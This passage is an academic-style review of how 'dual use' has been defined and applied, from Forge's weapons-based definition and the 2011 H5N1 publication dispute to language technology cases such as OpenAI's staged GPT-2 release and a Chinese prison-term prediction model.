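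Others besides Forge looked to context. In the same volume of the journal, Pustovit and Williams (2008), in *Philosophical Aspects of Dual Use Technologies*, contrast a narrow American usage with a broad European one. They say American writers apply the term to particular technologies and experiments that could seriously threaten society, while European scientists usually hold that duality is not inherent in a technology and can appear or disappear as social relations change. *Possibilities, Intentions and Threats* (2012) cites Forge and argues that a definition should add threats and intentions to the Fink committee's list of experiments. Hähnel also favours a view based on social context, combined with the properties of the item and the intentions of its users. *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?*, an article on artificial intelligence in civilian and defence research, describes Forge as looking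 only at the character of the item, which is a misreading because he looks to context.

### The definition, clause by clause

Forge provisionally defines an item as dual use if there is a high enough risk that people will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat that they will use it in an improvised weapon. In both cases, the item's purpose must not be to develop weapons.

The definition begins with "an item (knowledge, technology, artefact)", so it has no list of microbes or chemicals, which deals with one of Resnik's worries. The model of an attack on the milk supply is knowledge, and it was made to help prevent such an attack. It would be dual use if the risk of someone using it to plan a poisoning were high enough and poison in the milk counts as a weapon.

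The clause on risk covers the spraying technique and the nuclear physics. It is loosely worded, because it refers to a risk that an item "can be used" for a weapon, and Forge had just rejected mere possibility as a test. His discussion of research findings is a better guide, since it concerns how likely people are to use them. The words "sufficiently high" leave Resnik's question about percentages unanswered.

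The threat clause covers the fertiliser and makes the intentions of possible users relevant. Forge's position on artefacts therefore falls between that of the advisory board and that of Kaffee and colleagues, because it requires a group to intend the attack already, but not to have carried it out.

The last clause requires that weapons development is not "the intended or primary purpose". This excludes purpose-built weapons and their parts, but research on defence against weapons is harder to classify. Miller and Selgelid describe Project Jefferson, a secret American biodefence project that involved making a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax to reproduce Russian results. Its defenders could say the purpose was protection, which would make the work a candidate for dual use, while a critic could say the project had developed a component of a weapon. The clause gives no rule for choosing between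 these descriptions.

### Harmful items and reverse dual use

Forge's definition excludes nuclear waste that could go into a dirty bomb, samples of anthrax and smallpox, and poison gases such as sarin, because he thinks they have no good use. It also excludes the know-how for improvising a weapon. He wants people to guard these things closely, but for reasons other than dual use.

The argument works better for nuclear waste than for pathogens. He concedes that scientists might learn something useful from working on anthrax, and vaccine research is an example. Whether a sample has a good use seems to depend on who holds it, much as the fertiliser's status depends on where people sell it.

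Forge calls the opposite case, in which an item has a bad main purpose and a good secondary one, "a kind of reverse dual use". The internet might qualify, since he counts military technologies as examples of bad primary purposes and *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?* mentions the internet as a defence innovation that found civilian uses. He leaves such cases out because nobody needs to prevent a good secondary use. Hähnel similarly says that something designed for a military purpose is not in itself dual use, although it may later enter civilian life.

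The civil-military definition has no such one-way rule. Under EU law, an item with both civil and military uses is dual use whichever use came first. Kaffee and colleagues side with Forge, so a program that a ministry built to unmask dissidents would not become dual use in their sense if historians later used it to date old texts.

### What a definition limited to weapons leaves out

Forge counts only weapons as the bad use. This keeps the category small and spares reviewers from weighing every possible harm. He later accepted that the discussion could extend to other harmful activities, but thought these would be more controversial.

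He also counts all weapons development as bad, including work that friendly states do for their own defence. He calls this "an unargued assumption" in the note, although he had defended it elsewhere. The assumption puts governments in an uncomfortable position, because the most advanced states regulate dual-use items and also have first access to them. If they want to turn research into new weapons, he sees little to stop them except domestic politics or a voluntary halt by weapons scientists. Someone who thinks some weapons are justified could keep the structure of his definition but would have to say which weapons count as a bad use.

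The limit to weapons in Forge's definition matters more for computing. If a secret police force uses the historian's stylometry program to identify an anonymous blogger, the malicious-reuse definition covers the case. Forge's definition does not, because the police used the program to find a person, not to design or build a weapon.

Fraud raises the same problem. Suppose an engineer writes a program that gives patients with throat cancer a synthetic copy of their own voice, and a thief uses it to imitate a woman's son and ask her for money. Only the thief means harm, but again there is no weapon. Forge's note does not define "weapon", and stretching the word to cover any means of doing harm would make the definition too wide again, because almost any tool would count. Resnik's examples of computer networks and power grids are less clear, since many people would call a program that shuts down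 a power station a weapon.

Other writers use the term for harms of this kind. *Consent and its discontents* discusses UK Biobank, a store of health data from British volunteers. It starts from Miller and Selgelid's description and suggests that some uses of the data may look permissible at first but later lead to an objectionable "dual use". *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* counts any unethical or malicious application as misuse, in civilian as well as military settings, which would include both the police and the thief.

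Miller himself later looked for a middle course in *Dual Use Science and Technology, Ethics and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2018). He concedes that a definition in terms of good and bad uses is too broad, because it would make the machete dual use: farmers work with machetes, and killers used them in the Rwandan genocide. He also finds a definition restricted to weapons of mass destruction too narrow. His preferred definition, which he calls preliminary, covers harm done with weapons and also large-scale harm that need not involve weapons. It could include a government's use of a research tool to watch a whole population, or a fraud against millions of people. It would still exclude the cases of the single blogger and the mother who loses her savings, because the harm to each is small in scale.

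Some later writers cite Forge but leave out the limit in his definition. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026) cite him for the general idea that people can use technology for good and intended purposes or misuse it to cause harm. This idea is much closer to the description Resnik had found too vague than to the definition Forge wrote in reply.

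## Responsibility for what other people do with research, 2011 to 2018

In malicious reuse, a second person's deliberate choice comes between the research and the harm. Forge's definition covers items that people might turn into weapons, but it does not cover how much responsibility researchers bear if somebody does. A dispute over bird flu made this question urgent in 2011.

### The bird flu experiments

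In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass between ferrets, which stand in for people in influenza research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result. According to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, the US government funded both studies. At the time, people caught H5N1 only from birds, and 59 per cent of known patients died, as Evans notes in *Dual-use decision making* (2015).

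Neither team was trying to make a weapon. Both described public health benefits from the start, and supporters hoped the results would help people develop vaccines and drugs and monitor bird populations for dangerous mutations. But Fouchier himself called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", as *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts.

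Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The editors saw that someone might use the results to make a weapon and asked the US biosecurity board, NSABB, for its opinion. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, the board was specifically worried that the knowledge, "in the hands of malevolent individuals, organizations, or governments", could lead to a pandemic deadlier than the one in 1918.

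In December the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. It advised the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments, though researchers with a legitimate need could still get them. No scientific journal had received such a request before.

The board changed its mind within months. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a call for full publication at the end of a meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012. The board then reviewed revised manuscripts, concluded that the research was less dangerous than it had seemed, and recommended publishing both. Ken Berns, a board member, gave the further reason that there was no good international mechanism for passing the missing details to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to take on the job. *Nature* published Kawaoka's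 paper online on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year.

The board reversed its position because it had lowered its estimate of the danger and found that its remedy would not work. It did not decide whether a terrorist's guilt would excuse the virologists.

### Misuse and accident

The board also feared that other laboratories would repeat the experiments and let the virus escape. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes this worry as secondary, at least at first. Only the fear of misuse concerns malicious reuse. If a careful virologist repeats the work and a technician catches the virus, a reuser has caused harm that nobody intended.

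The two fears have often appeared together since then. *The dual use of research ethics committees* (Salloch, 2018) observes that people typically use "dual use research of concern" for deliberate misuse, whereas debates about gain-of-function research cover both misuse and accidents. The United States stopped funding some of this research in 2014, mainly because of mishaps in which people had been near dangerous pathogens or samples had become contaminated.

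Better containment makes an escape less likely but doesn't stop a stranger from following a published method. Leaving the method out of the paper could reduce both risks, because fewer laboratories would be able to repeat the work.

The researchers' response mostly addressed accidents. In January 2012, 39 of them announced a 60-day pause in experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, they extended the pause and ended it after a year. During the pause, the signatories made no new viruses that could escape, but the pause did not remove anything from the two papers.

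### Intended and foreseen harm

Rappert and Selgelid (2013), in *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, collected essays on what researchers owe to the people whom others might harm. A natural defence for a virologist is that an attack was never part of the plan. The doctrine of double effect gives this defence a precise form. It goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who held that a private person may never intend to kill but may use lethal force in self-defence, because the defender intends only to survive. In its modern form, an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible if it meets four conditions:

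- the act is good or neutral in itself;
- the person does not intend the bad effect;
- the good effect does not come about through the bad one;
- the good effect is important enough to compensate for the bad one.

Publishing a paper on bird flu is not wrong in itself, the virologist does not want an attack, and developing a vaccine does not require an attack. The remaining question is whether the good outweighs the risk, which does not depend on the virologist's intentions.

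The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke argues in the same volume that dual use is not a typical case of double effect. In one of her typical cases, a driver whose brakes fail on a hill swerves to avoid oncoming traffic and children on a crossing, foreseeing that the car will hit a pedestrian. That harm is direct and close to certain. Harm from research may never happen, and researchers often cannot estimate its probability and would contribute to it only through somebody else's act.

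Uniacke sees no reason in principle to exclude harm done by another person from the doctrine, but she thinks it matters how the two acts are connected. She imagines that the Gestapo threaten to kill a hostage unless someone reveals where a Jewish family is hiding. The person who refuses can foresee the killing but has not given the Gestapo the means to do it. A bartender who serves drinks for years can foresee that some customer will drive home drunk and perhaps kill someone, and has helped to make that possible. A researcher who publishes a dangerous method is in a similar position.

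She concludes from such cases that a person is answerable for what somebody else does if they can reasonably foresee the act and they supply the means or opportunity for it. An answerable person must take the harm into account beforehand and be able to justify the risk afterwards. They also have a stronger duty than a bystander to try to prevent the harm.

Comparing the virologist to a bartender probably makes the virologist look worse than the facts warrant. Drunk drivers are common, so a bartender can be almost sure of serving one eventually, but attacks with pathogens have been rare. Drink is also enough to make a customer drunk, whereas a published method is only part of what an attacker needs. If Marris and colleagues are right about tacit knowledge, the method is a small part for an amateur and a larger part for a trained virologist. Uniacke's two conditions, foresight and help, are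 therefore matters of degree, and she does not say how much of either is enough. She also wonders whether these conclusions require the doctrine of double effect, and her conditions can stand without it.

Forge's chapter in the volume is stricter. He argues that scientists have a duty to look ahead, and that they should justify research with a known harmful use as if that use were its main object. In his view, good uses count in favour of the research only if they prevent harm. This works reasonably well for vaccines but gives an odd result for the historian's stylometry program. Dating a Platonic dialogue prevents no harm, so the program's scholarly value could not offset even a modest risk that a secret police force would use it.

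### Weighing the chance of misuse

Douglas's chapter in Rappert and Selgelid offers a way to compare the good with the harm. For each option, a researcher lists the states of the world it could produce and gives each state a value and a probability. The researcher then multiplies the two for each state and adds up the results to get the option's expected value.

His example is a simplified flu experiment with a 50 per cent chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5 per cent chance of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 people. If the team does not do the experiment, neither will happen. The expected gain is 0.5 × 5,000, or 2,500 lives, and the expected loss is 0.05 × 100,000, or 5,000 lives. The expected net loss is 2,500 lives, so the team should not do the experiment. The gain and the loss would be equal if the chance of an attack were 2.5 per cent.

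Douglas adds that in real cases someone else might produce the same knowledge. The researcher is then choosing between two gambles, and the only thing that counts is the difference between them:

*net lives saved = 5,000 × (increase in the chance of a vaccine) − 100,000 × (increase in the chance of an attack)*

All the numbers in the table are invented. Douglas supplied those in the top row, and the other rows vary them.

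| Situation | Chance of a vaccine with / without the experiment | Chance of an attack with / without the experiment | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else could do the work | 50% / 0% | 5% / 0% | −2,500 |
| Misuse is less likely | 50% / 0% | 1% / 0% | +1,500 |
| The attacker could probably manage anyway | 50% / 0% | 5% / 4% | +1,500 |
| Rival teams would probably do the work anyway | 50% / 40% | 5% / 4% | −500 |

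If an attacker could probably manage without the experiment, the experiment adds only one percentage point to the risk. This has the same effect on the total as if the misuse were very unlikely. But if rival teams would probably develop the vaccine too, the researcher can claim only a small part of the benefit, and the total is negative again. Anyone who argues that somebody else will do the work anyway has to discount the benefit as well as the harm.

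In his 2014 article, Douglas doubts that individual scientists make so little difference. He points to the pause in bird flu research, which held for a year even though any signatory could have broken it. A delay of that length might give governments time to prepare defences or new rules. Small delays could also add up, since later discoveries build on earlier ones. Even a scientist whose contribution makes no difference may have reason not to join a group that together enables a wrong.

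The bird flu pause shows that scientists can slow a field down if they act together. But Fouchier and Kawaoka had reached similar results at about the same time, so if only one of them had stopped, the other's work would probably still have caused alarm.

The total also depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows. Michael Smithson, a psychologist who wrote another chapter in Rappert and Selgelid, shows how arbitrary such a number can be. Someone who knows nothing about three greyhounds might give each a one-in-three chance of winning. If ties are included, there are seven possible outcomes, and the same reasoning gives each dog a one-in-seven chance of winning outright. Similarly, a reviewer who divides a paper's future into "misused" and "not misused" would start from a 50 per cent chance of misuse, while one who lists ten possible uses, one of them harmful, would start from 10 per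 cent. Either figure would rule out Douglas's experiment, though neither is based on any information about terrorists.

Douglas accepts that the estimates will be poor, and that people may be biased or lack the time to make them. He suggests treating the result as an imperfect guide, and leaving the calculation to a committee or replacing it with simple rules in ordinary cases. A scientist might also reasonably prefer a safe option to a gamble with the same expected value, which the basic calculation does not allow for.

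So far the calculation treats a death in a terrorist attack like a death from any other cause. Douglas records the objection that a scientist should give less weight to harm that someone else chooses to do, since the scientist is at most an accomplice. He notes that a formula can include weights for such moral factors. With the numbers in his original example, counting each death from the attack as half a death would bring the total to zero, and any larger discount would favour the experiment. The formula makes the size of the discount explicit, but the discount does not reduce the harm to the people who die, and the formula gives no reason to choose a half over a tenth.

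### Refusing to consider the uses

Some scientists have refused to weigh the uses of their work. Douglas calls the view that scientists may decide what to study without morally appraising how people are likely to use the results "scientific isolationism". J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, said that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead, and argue about what to do with it after you have succeeded.

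Douglas objects that we do not accept this from people who make other tools. We expect an arms manufacturer to consider how its customers will use the weapons, and a company that sells cleaning chemicals to consider whether they will end up in illegal drugs. Douglas thinks a manufacturer's duty to consider these uses may be somewhat weaker if it neither intends misuse nor is directly responsible for it, but that the duty remains.

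He gives more weight to the defence that moral work can be divided between people. A lawyer can argue for one side because the legal system as a whole is supposed to produce fair verdicts. Scientists could likewise pursue the truth while experts in security and ethics assess how their findings might be used. This would avoid duplicated effort and leave each judgement to the people best able to make it. But it works only if the experts make those assessments, and in 2014 Douglas judged that nobody was doing so for many kinds of research. Scientists in a field without such experts cannot assume that someone else has assessed the uses of their work.

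### The people between the research and the harm

In his chapter in Rappert and Selgelid, Miller argues that because scientists produce knowledge jointly, building on and checking one another's results, they can also share responsibility for its foreseeable effects. Their shares need not be equal or small. If five men each stab a sixth man, each can be fully responsible for his death, even if no single wound was necessary or sufficient to kill him. But a scientist who made a tiny contribution to the Human Genome Project would bear only a minimal share of responsibility for what came of it.

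Miller bases scientists' duty on what he calls the "no means to harm" principle, under which one should not foreseeably "provide others with the means to intentionally do great harm". It applies whether or not the scientist intends to provide those means, and it assumes that the others will do great harm if they get the chance. The principle has exceptions. For example, it can be right to give guns to the police so that they can defend people.

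The principle's assumption about what others will do limits it considerably. In 2011 the biosecurity board asked whether malevolent people could use the bird flu papers to cause a pandemic, which is a much easier condition to meet than whether they would do so. Miller says that applying the principle takes judgement because future harms are uncertain. In practice, a reviewer would have to rely on something like Douglas's probabilities.

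Miller thinks another person's choice does affect blame. If someone else uses scientists' work to build a weapon of mass destruction, he says, the scientists may well have diminished responsibility for the deaths, though not necessarily none. They may have none if the harm was improbable, lay far in the future and came about through the actions of many other people. He also separates responsibility for an attack from responsibility for failing to take precautions against it, and thinks many dual-use cases are of the second kind.

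Shared responsibility can easily lead to nobody acting. Miller describes how competition makes this worse. A company may go ahead with a dangerous experiment because it expects a less scrupulous rival to do so. Universities also compete for status, and governments for military advantage. He therefore considers rules that assign definite tasks, such as licences for certain techniques, compulsory training and security checks on staff. Williams-Jones later made a related point, calling responsibility distributed because no single person oversees everything that happens to research.

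Miller's definitions of dual use limit this duty. His 2013 definition requires that the possible harm be very great and that the research provide a new means of causing it. The first baseball bat fails the second condition, because people had always hit one another with solid objects. This condition resembles the comparison in Douglas's calculation, since a bat adds very little to what an attacker could already do.

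Miller's 2018 definition does not require weapons, because gain-of-function research need not have a military purpose or involve turning a pathogen into a weapon. But it does require harm without weapons to be large in scale, so it excludes the case where the secret police use the historian's program to help jail one blogger. Uniacke's two conditions set no minimum scale of harm, so the programmer could be answerable under her test if the police's act was foreseeable.

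Evans looks more closely at the people who use a researcher's results. A result about bird flu protects nobody until companies develop and test a vaccine, factories produce enough of it, and health services deliver it. These people work towards a shared goal, and a failure at any stage can waste the research. But a terrorist is more like a parasite on science, who takes the results without cooperating with the scientists.

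This weakens the case for some research. If the vaccine in Douglas's example has only an even chance of reaching patients in time, the expected benefit falls from 2,500 lives to 1,250, and the experiment is worth doing only if the chance of an attack is below 1.25 per cent. Evans also reports doubts about whether a natural pandemic virus would have the changes that the researchers made. But harmful uses can also depend on long chains of cooperation, as the Soviet biological weapons programme did, so the route to harm is likely to be much shorter than the route to a vaccine only for a small group or a lone attacker.

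Evans calls security "positional", meaning that one person's safety depends on another's inability to do harm. People outside the laboratory can therefore help prevent misuse. Funders can change which projects they support, teachers can introduce students to biosafety, and police and hospitals can prepare to detect an attack. Censoring a paper is only one option, and may be a poor one if the weakness lies in another institution. But Evans warns that giving schools and health services a security role could interfere with their main work.

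### What the reuser's malice leaves to the developer

The malicious-reuse definition does not mention what the developer could have foreseen. Suppose three programmers each release a stylometry program for historians, and a secret police force uses each one to find and jail a dissident. The first programmer had no way of knowing that the method worked on blogs. The second foresaw the danger and gave the program only to historians she knew, but one of them secretly sold it. The third had read warnings about this use and put the program online for anyone to download.

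All three cases are dual use under the definition, because none of the programmers meant any harm. Yet the third programmer is much more responsible than the other two, having knowingly given the police the means without taking any precautions. The malice of the police cannot explain this difference, since it is the same in all three cases. That malice may reduce each programmer's share of the blame for the arrest, but the duty to look ahead applies when a programmer decides whether to release the program, before anyone knows who will reuse it.

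## Language technology adopts the term and separates misuse from harmful main use, 2016 to 2021

In 2016, researchers in language technology had published little about ethics. Hovy and Spruit searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of the field's papers, for words beginning with "ethic" and got three results, including a panel discussion and a book review. They explain that the field used to study texts such as news reports and novels, which were already public and often old, so an analysis seldom affected the people who wrote them. Social media posts come from living people, whom an analysis can affect directly.

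Their paper offered the field a set of terms for possible harms. Most describe faults in data, models or the choice of topics. "Exclusion", for instance, means that a program works worse for groups that its training data leave out. The last term, dual use, covers harm that can remain after researchers have dealt with all the other faults.

### Unintended by the developer

Hovy and Spruit write that even researchers who intend no harm can produce "unintended consequences that negatively affect people's lives". They give four examples, each with a benefit and a harm. The last column of the table is not in their paper.

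| Technique | Benefit | Harm | Does the user mean to do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced text analysis | Better search and educational tools | The tools work worse on non-standard language and so reinforce norms of "correct" usage | No |
| Stylometry | Tracing the origin of historic texts | Exposing political dissenters | Yes |
| Text classification | Decoding slang and hidden messages | Censorship | Yes |
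| Review analysis | Detecting fake reviews | Generating fake reviews | Yes |

In the first example, nobody wants the harm. A school might buy a program to help pupils with their writing, only for it to keep correcting a pupil who writes in dialect. In the other three examples, somebody has to decide to expose a dissenter, suppress a message or deceive a customer, so the consequences are unintended only by the developer.

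Kaffee and colleagues later reported that Hovy and Spruit describe dual use as "unintended consequences of research", and objected that this excludes malicious reuse. But the phrase comes from a sentence about who funds research, and three of Hovy and Spruit's four examples are deliberate acts. They also conclude from the examples that researchers should pay more attention to how "other people appropriate NLP technology for their own purposes". Their account therefore includes malicious reuse but doesn't separate it from accidental harm.

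The two need different remedies. A developer can help the pupil by training the program on more varied language, which is close to what Hovy and Spruit recommend for exclusion. The same improvement would help a censor, whose program would recognize more slang. Hovy and Spruit say that dual-use problems seem "hardly addressable" by an individual researcher and need a concerted effort by the whole field. This is true of the censor's case but much less so of the pupil's.

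### GPT-2 and the fear of misuse

Three years later, in February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld it because of what other people might do with it. OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a given opening for several paragraphs, though OpenAI admitted that it sometimes repeated itself or described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

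In its announcement *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI expected such models to improve writing assistants, translation and speech recognition. It also listed four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, producing abusive or fake posts, and producing spam and phishing messages. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

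All four would be malicious reuse in the later sense, since OpenAI did not build the model to deceive anyone. But OpenAI also gave a broader reason in the announcement for withholding it, the risk of "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Biased language can appear when neither the developer nor the user wants it. In OpenAI's later report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) treat misuse and bias separately. They examine misuse by asking who might attempt it, and bias by testing what the model writes. They found, for example, that the model tended to describe a criminal as a man.

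OpenAI released the model in four sizes over nine months. The smallest, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), came out in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI staggered the releases to give researchers time to study each version before the next one appeared, and to give the public time to become more wary of what it read.

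Solaiman and colleagues describe this as a staged release that began in February. In the original announcement, OpenAI mentioned no stages and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" in May, and MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of the company's stance.

#### What OpenAI found

OpenAI divided possible attackers into three groups: people with few skills and resources, people who could build a tool for spam or fake news, and well-funded groups, such as those working for states. It then watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements.

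It found people discussing misuse in public forums but no direct misuse there. Most of them understood little about machine learning, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought media attention after the February announcement had prompted the discussion, which would mean that OpenAI's warning helped create the interest OpenAI was monitoring.

This evidence is of little use for judging the most capable attackers, who don't usually plan operations on public forums. The report acknowledges this and adds that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models, but it doesn't say why.

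Outside researchers tested what an attacker could do with GPT-2. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had the model continue a *New York Times* article and selected the most readable results. Readers found those from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66 per cent of the time. They found those from the two larger versions credible about 75 per cent of the time, a rate statistically similar to that for real *Times* articles. A team at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing, and the resulting models could produce text consistent with each ideology. Both experiments are evidence that GPT-2 could be misused, but they don't show that anyone had used it to deceive or recruit people.

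OpenAI also built a detector that recognised text from the full model with about 95 per cent accuracy. It published the code and acknowledged that the detector was dual use, because people could use it to learn how to evade detection. Hovy and Spruit's example of fake reviews involves the same difficulty, with the roles reversed.

#### The objections

Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academics in language technology reacted mostly negatively, including by complaining that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was seeking publicity. Packt Hub quoted the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who said that withholding the model inflated its reputation and prevented others from replicating the work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, took no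 position on whether OpenAI should have released the model, but criticised how it handled the decision and warned against hinting at dangers without evidence.

Withholding a model also achieves little if other people can build it. A student in Munich replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published its own replication. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues pointed out in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being difficult to replicate. By November OpenAI had accepted part of this argument, writing that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy because motivated people could reproduce the results.

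In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, published in The Gradient, Zhang (2019) distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He argued that knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, but people who know that photographs can be faked are harder to fool, so the best defence against a deceptive technology is to publicise it. He cited Photoshop as one that society had survived.

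*OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, The Gradient, argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Zhang's argument is also weaker for text than for pictures, because a customer who knows that some reviews are fake still can't tell which ones, and may stop trusting the honest ones. But the disagreement over policy was fairly small, because Zhang accepted that a short delay could be sensible for some deceptive technologies and asked OpenAI to commit to a date.

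The lack of visible misuse could mean either that the delay worked or that there was little to fear. Experience with later models suggests that OpenAI had at least partly misjudged what form misuse would take. OpenAI reported that its early precautions for GPT-3, the next model, focused on risks such as misleading political content. The misuse it then encountered included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies, which had been less prominent in its assessments.

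People still disagree about the episode. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described the initial decision as "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later left the company, objected in March 2025 that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that many security experts had thanked it for its caution (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He feared that the company was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

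Staged release also requires a developer to keep the unreleased version secure. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion. In 2022 its developer first offered the model only through a hosted service, and somebody leaked the model itself 12 days later.

### A program that predicts prison terms

While OpenAI was releasing GPT-2, another paper caused a dispute in which misuse was not the main issue. Researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Gridsum, a Beijing company, had built a program that predicts the length of a defendant's prison sentence. They presented it at EMNLP 2019, a major conference on language technology.

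Chen, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Charge-Based Prison Term Prediction with Deep Gating Network*, collected 238,749 criminal cases from records published by China's Supreme People's Court. The cases cover 157 types of charge and prison terms of 1 to 240 months. Their program predicts a term for each charge, whereas earlier programs predicted only the total term. They separated the charges because a defendant often faces several, and only part of a long case description is relevant to each.

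The program starts with the prosecutors' account of the case and a list of the charges. It converts the words into numbers and passes them through several layers. Each layer reads every word in the context of the words around it, then applies a filter that keeps the features relevant to one particular charge. Another network condenses what is left into a number of months. The program repeats this for every charge and combines the results with a simple rule:

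*total term = (longest single term + sum of all the terms) ÷ 2, up to a maximum of 240 months*

In the paper's example, a man got into a fight in a bar and later bit a police officer. The court sentenced him to 12 months for creating a disturbance and 12 months for obstructing public affairs. If the program predicted both terms correctly, it would estimate a total of (12 + 24) ÷ 2, or 18 months.

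The program did better than the other models in the comparison but was still often wrong. It predicted the exact term for 8.9 per cent of charges and came within 20 per cent of the true term for 42.6 per cent. It did poorly on long descriptions of gang crimes and on unusual cases, such as that of a defendant who had injured someone through excessive self-defence. It also lacked some facts that a judge would have, because its only input was the accusation.

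Chen and colleagues hoped their program would make criminal justice more efficient and fair, but they warned that it might learn past discrimination, that small details could cause errors, and that judges might rely on it too much. A mistake, they wrote, could take years from people's lives or free a dangerous criminal. They therefore recommended using the program only as "one anonymous checker" in a "Review Phase", when other judges check the presiding judge's decision.

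The test results suggest that the program would be a poor checker. If it had raised an alarm whenever its prediction differed from the judge's term by more than 20 per cent, it would have flagged about 57 per cent of charges in the test cases. The reviewing judges would have to recheck more than half of the sentences or learn to ignore the alarms. Because the program learned from past sentences, an alarm would mean only that a sentence was unusual, not that it was unjust.

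### The critics' case against the main use

Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020) used this paper as a test case in *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*. They asked whether the conference should have published it, who should make such a decision and on what basis. They stressed that they did not want to victimise the researchers.

Leins and colleagues began with the data, using questions from two existing proposals for documenting datasets. The paper they examined mentions no ethical review and no contact with defendants or court officials. The researchers had removed first names but left surnames and places, which could be enough to identify someone from a small community or an ethnic minority. A court might also later overturn a conviction, but the dataset would still record the person as guilty. Leins and colleagues noted that other researchers had published similar datasets at major conferences,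 but did not accept this as an excuse.

They then defined dual use as "the situation where a system developed for one purpose can be used for another". This is much broader than the malicious-reuse definition, since it requires neither harm nor malice. Their example was GPT-2. They praised OpenAI's efforts to study the risks but observed that such efforts were voluntary and that many institutions could not afford them.

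Leins and colleagues argued that the prison-term program raised a different problem. They worried mainly about its "*primary* use", and much less about the chance that somebody would misuse it. They asked how much weight judges should give the program if it informed a court, what biases it had learned, and whether those biases could lead to unequal sentences. They thought that courts arguably should not use algorithms at all for decisions about people's freedom.

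The two cases illustrate the difference between misuse and harmful main use. OpenAI feared that a stranger would use GPT-2 to deceive people. The prison-term program could do harm even if a conscientious judge used it exactly as Chen and colleagues proposed. Limiting access to trusted users might have reduced the danger from GPT-2, but it would not reduce the danger from the prison-term program, because the trusted users would be the courts.

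Chen and colleagues could reply that judges are biased too. Leins and colleagues themselves cite evidence of demographic bias in legal decisions in other countries, and a second opinion might catch some unfair sentences. But a program that has learned from biased judges is likely to repeat their bias. The reply would be stronger if Chen and colleagues had measured whether the program treated groups differently. As Leins and colleagues point out, Chen and colleagues mention this kind of bias but don't try to measure or reduce it.

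The case also shows that primary harmful use and unintended harm can overlap. Nobody involved wanted an unjust sentence, so the harm would be unintended, but it would also come from the program's main purpose. Kaffee and colleagues exclude both categories from dual use. They later cited Leins and colleagues for primary harmful use, although their own example was predicting reoffending, not prison terms.

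A single project can raise both kinds of problem. If a blackmailer searched the court records for a surname and a town and threatened to tell a former prisoner's employer, that would be malicious reuse of the dataset. Better anonymisation would help against the blackmailer, but it would not stop a judge from giving the program's prediction too much weight.

#### Who should decide

Leins and colleagues cited a precedent from biology. When Ron Fouchier wanted to publish his work on bird flu, the Dutch government made him apply for an export licence, which it later granted. The government thus used a law on trade in sensitive goods to control a scientific paper. Leins and colleagues thought algorithms differed from viruses in that they were unlikely to kill people and were not subject to export controls. The second point is too broad, because EU export law covers some software.

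In 2019, EMNLP reviewers had no rule allowing them to reject the prison-term paper on ethical grounds. The conference's call for papers covered matters such as originality and anonymous submission. For 2020, the organisers asked researchers to discuss ethical issues in their papers and reserved the right to reject work that broke a professional code of ethics.

Leins and colleagues welcomed this but found the code abstract, with principles such as "avoid harm". They suggested that papers with new datasets should include a statement about where the data came from, and that people who release code or models could be required to assess the risks and plan how to manage them. They doubted that the field's main association had the resources to act as an ethical gatekeeper, or that it should try.

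### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

A review at publication comes after researchers have chosen their data and built their program. A group of scholars at Stanford University moved the questions earlier, to when researchers apply for funding. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the first year of the Ethics and Society Review, which covered proposals to a large AI research grant programme.

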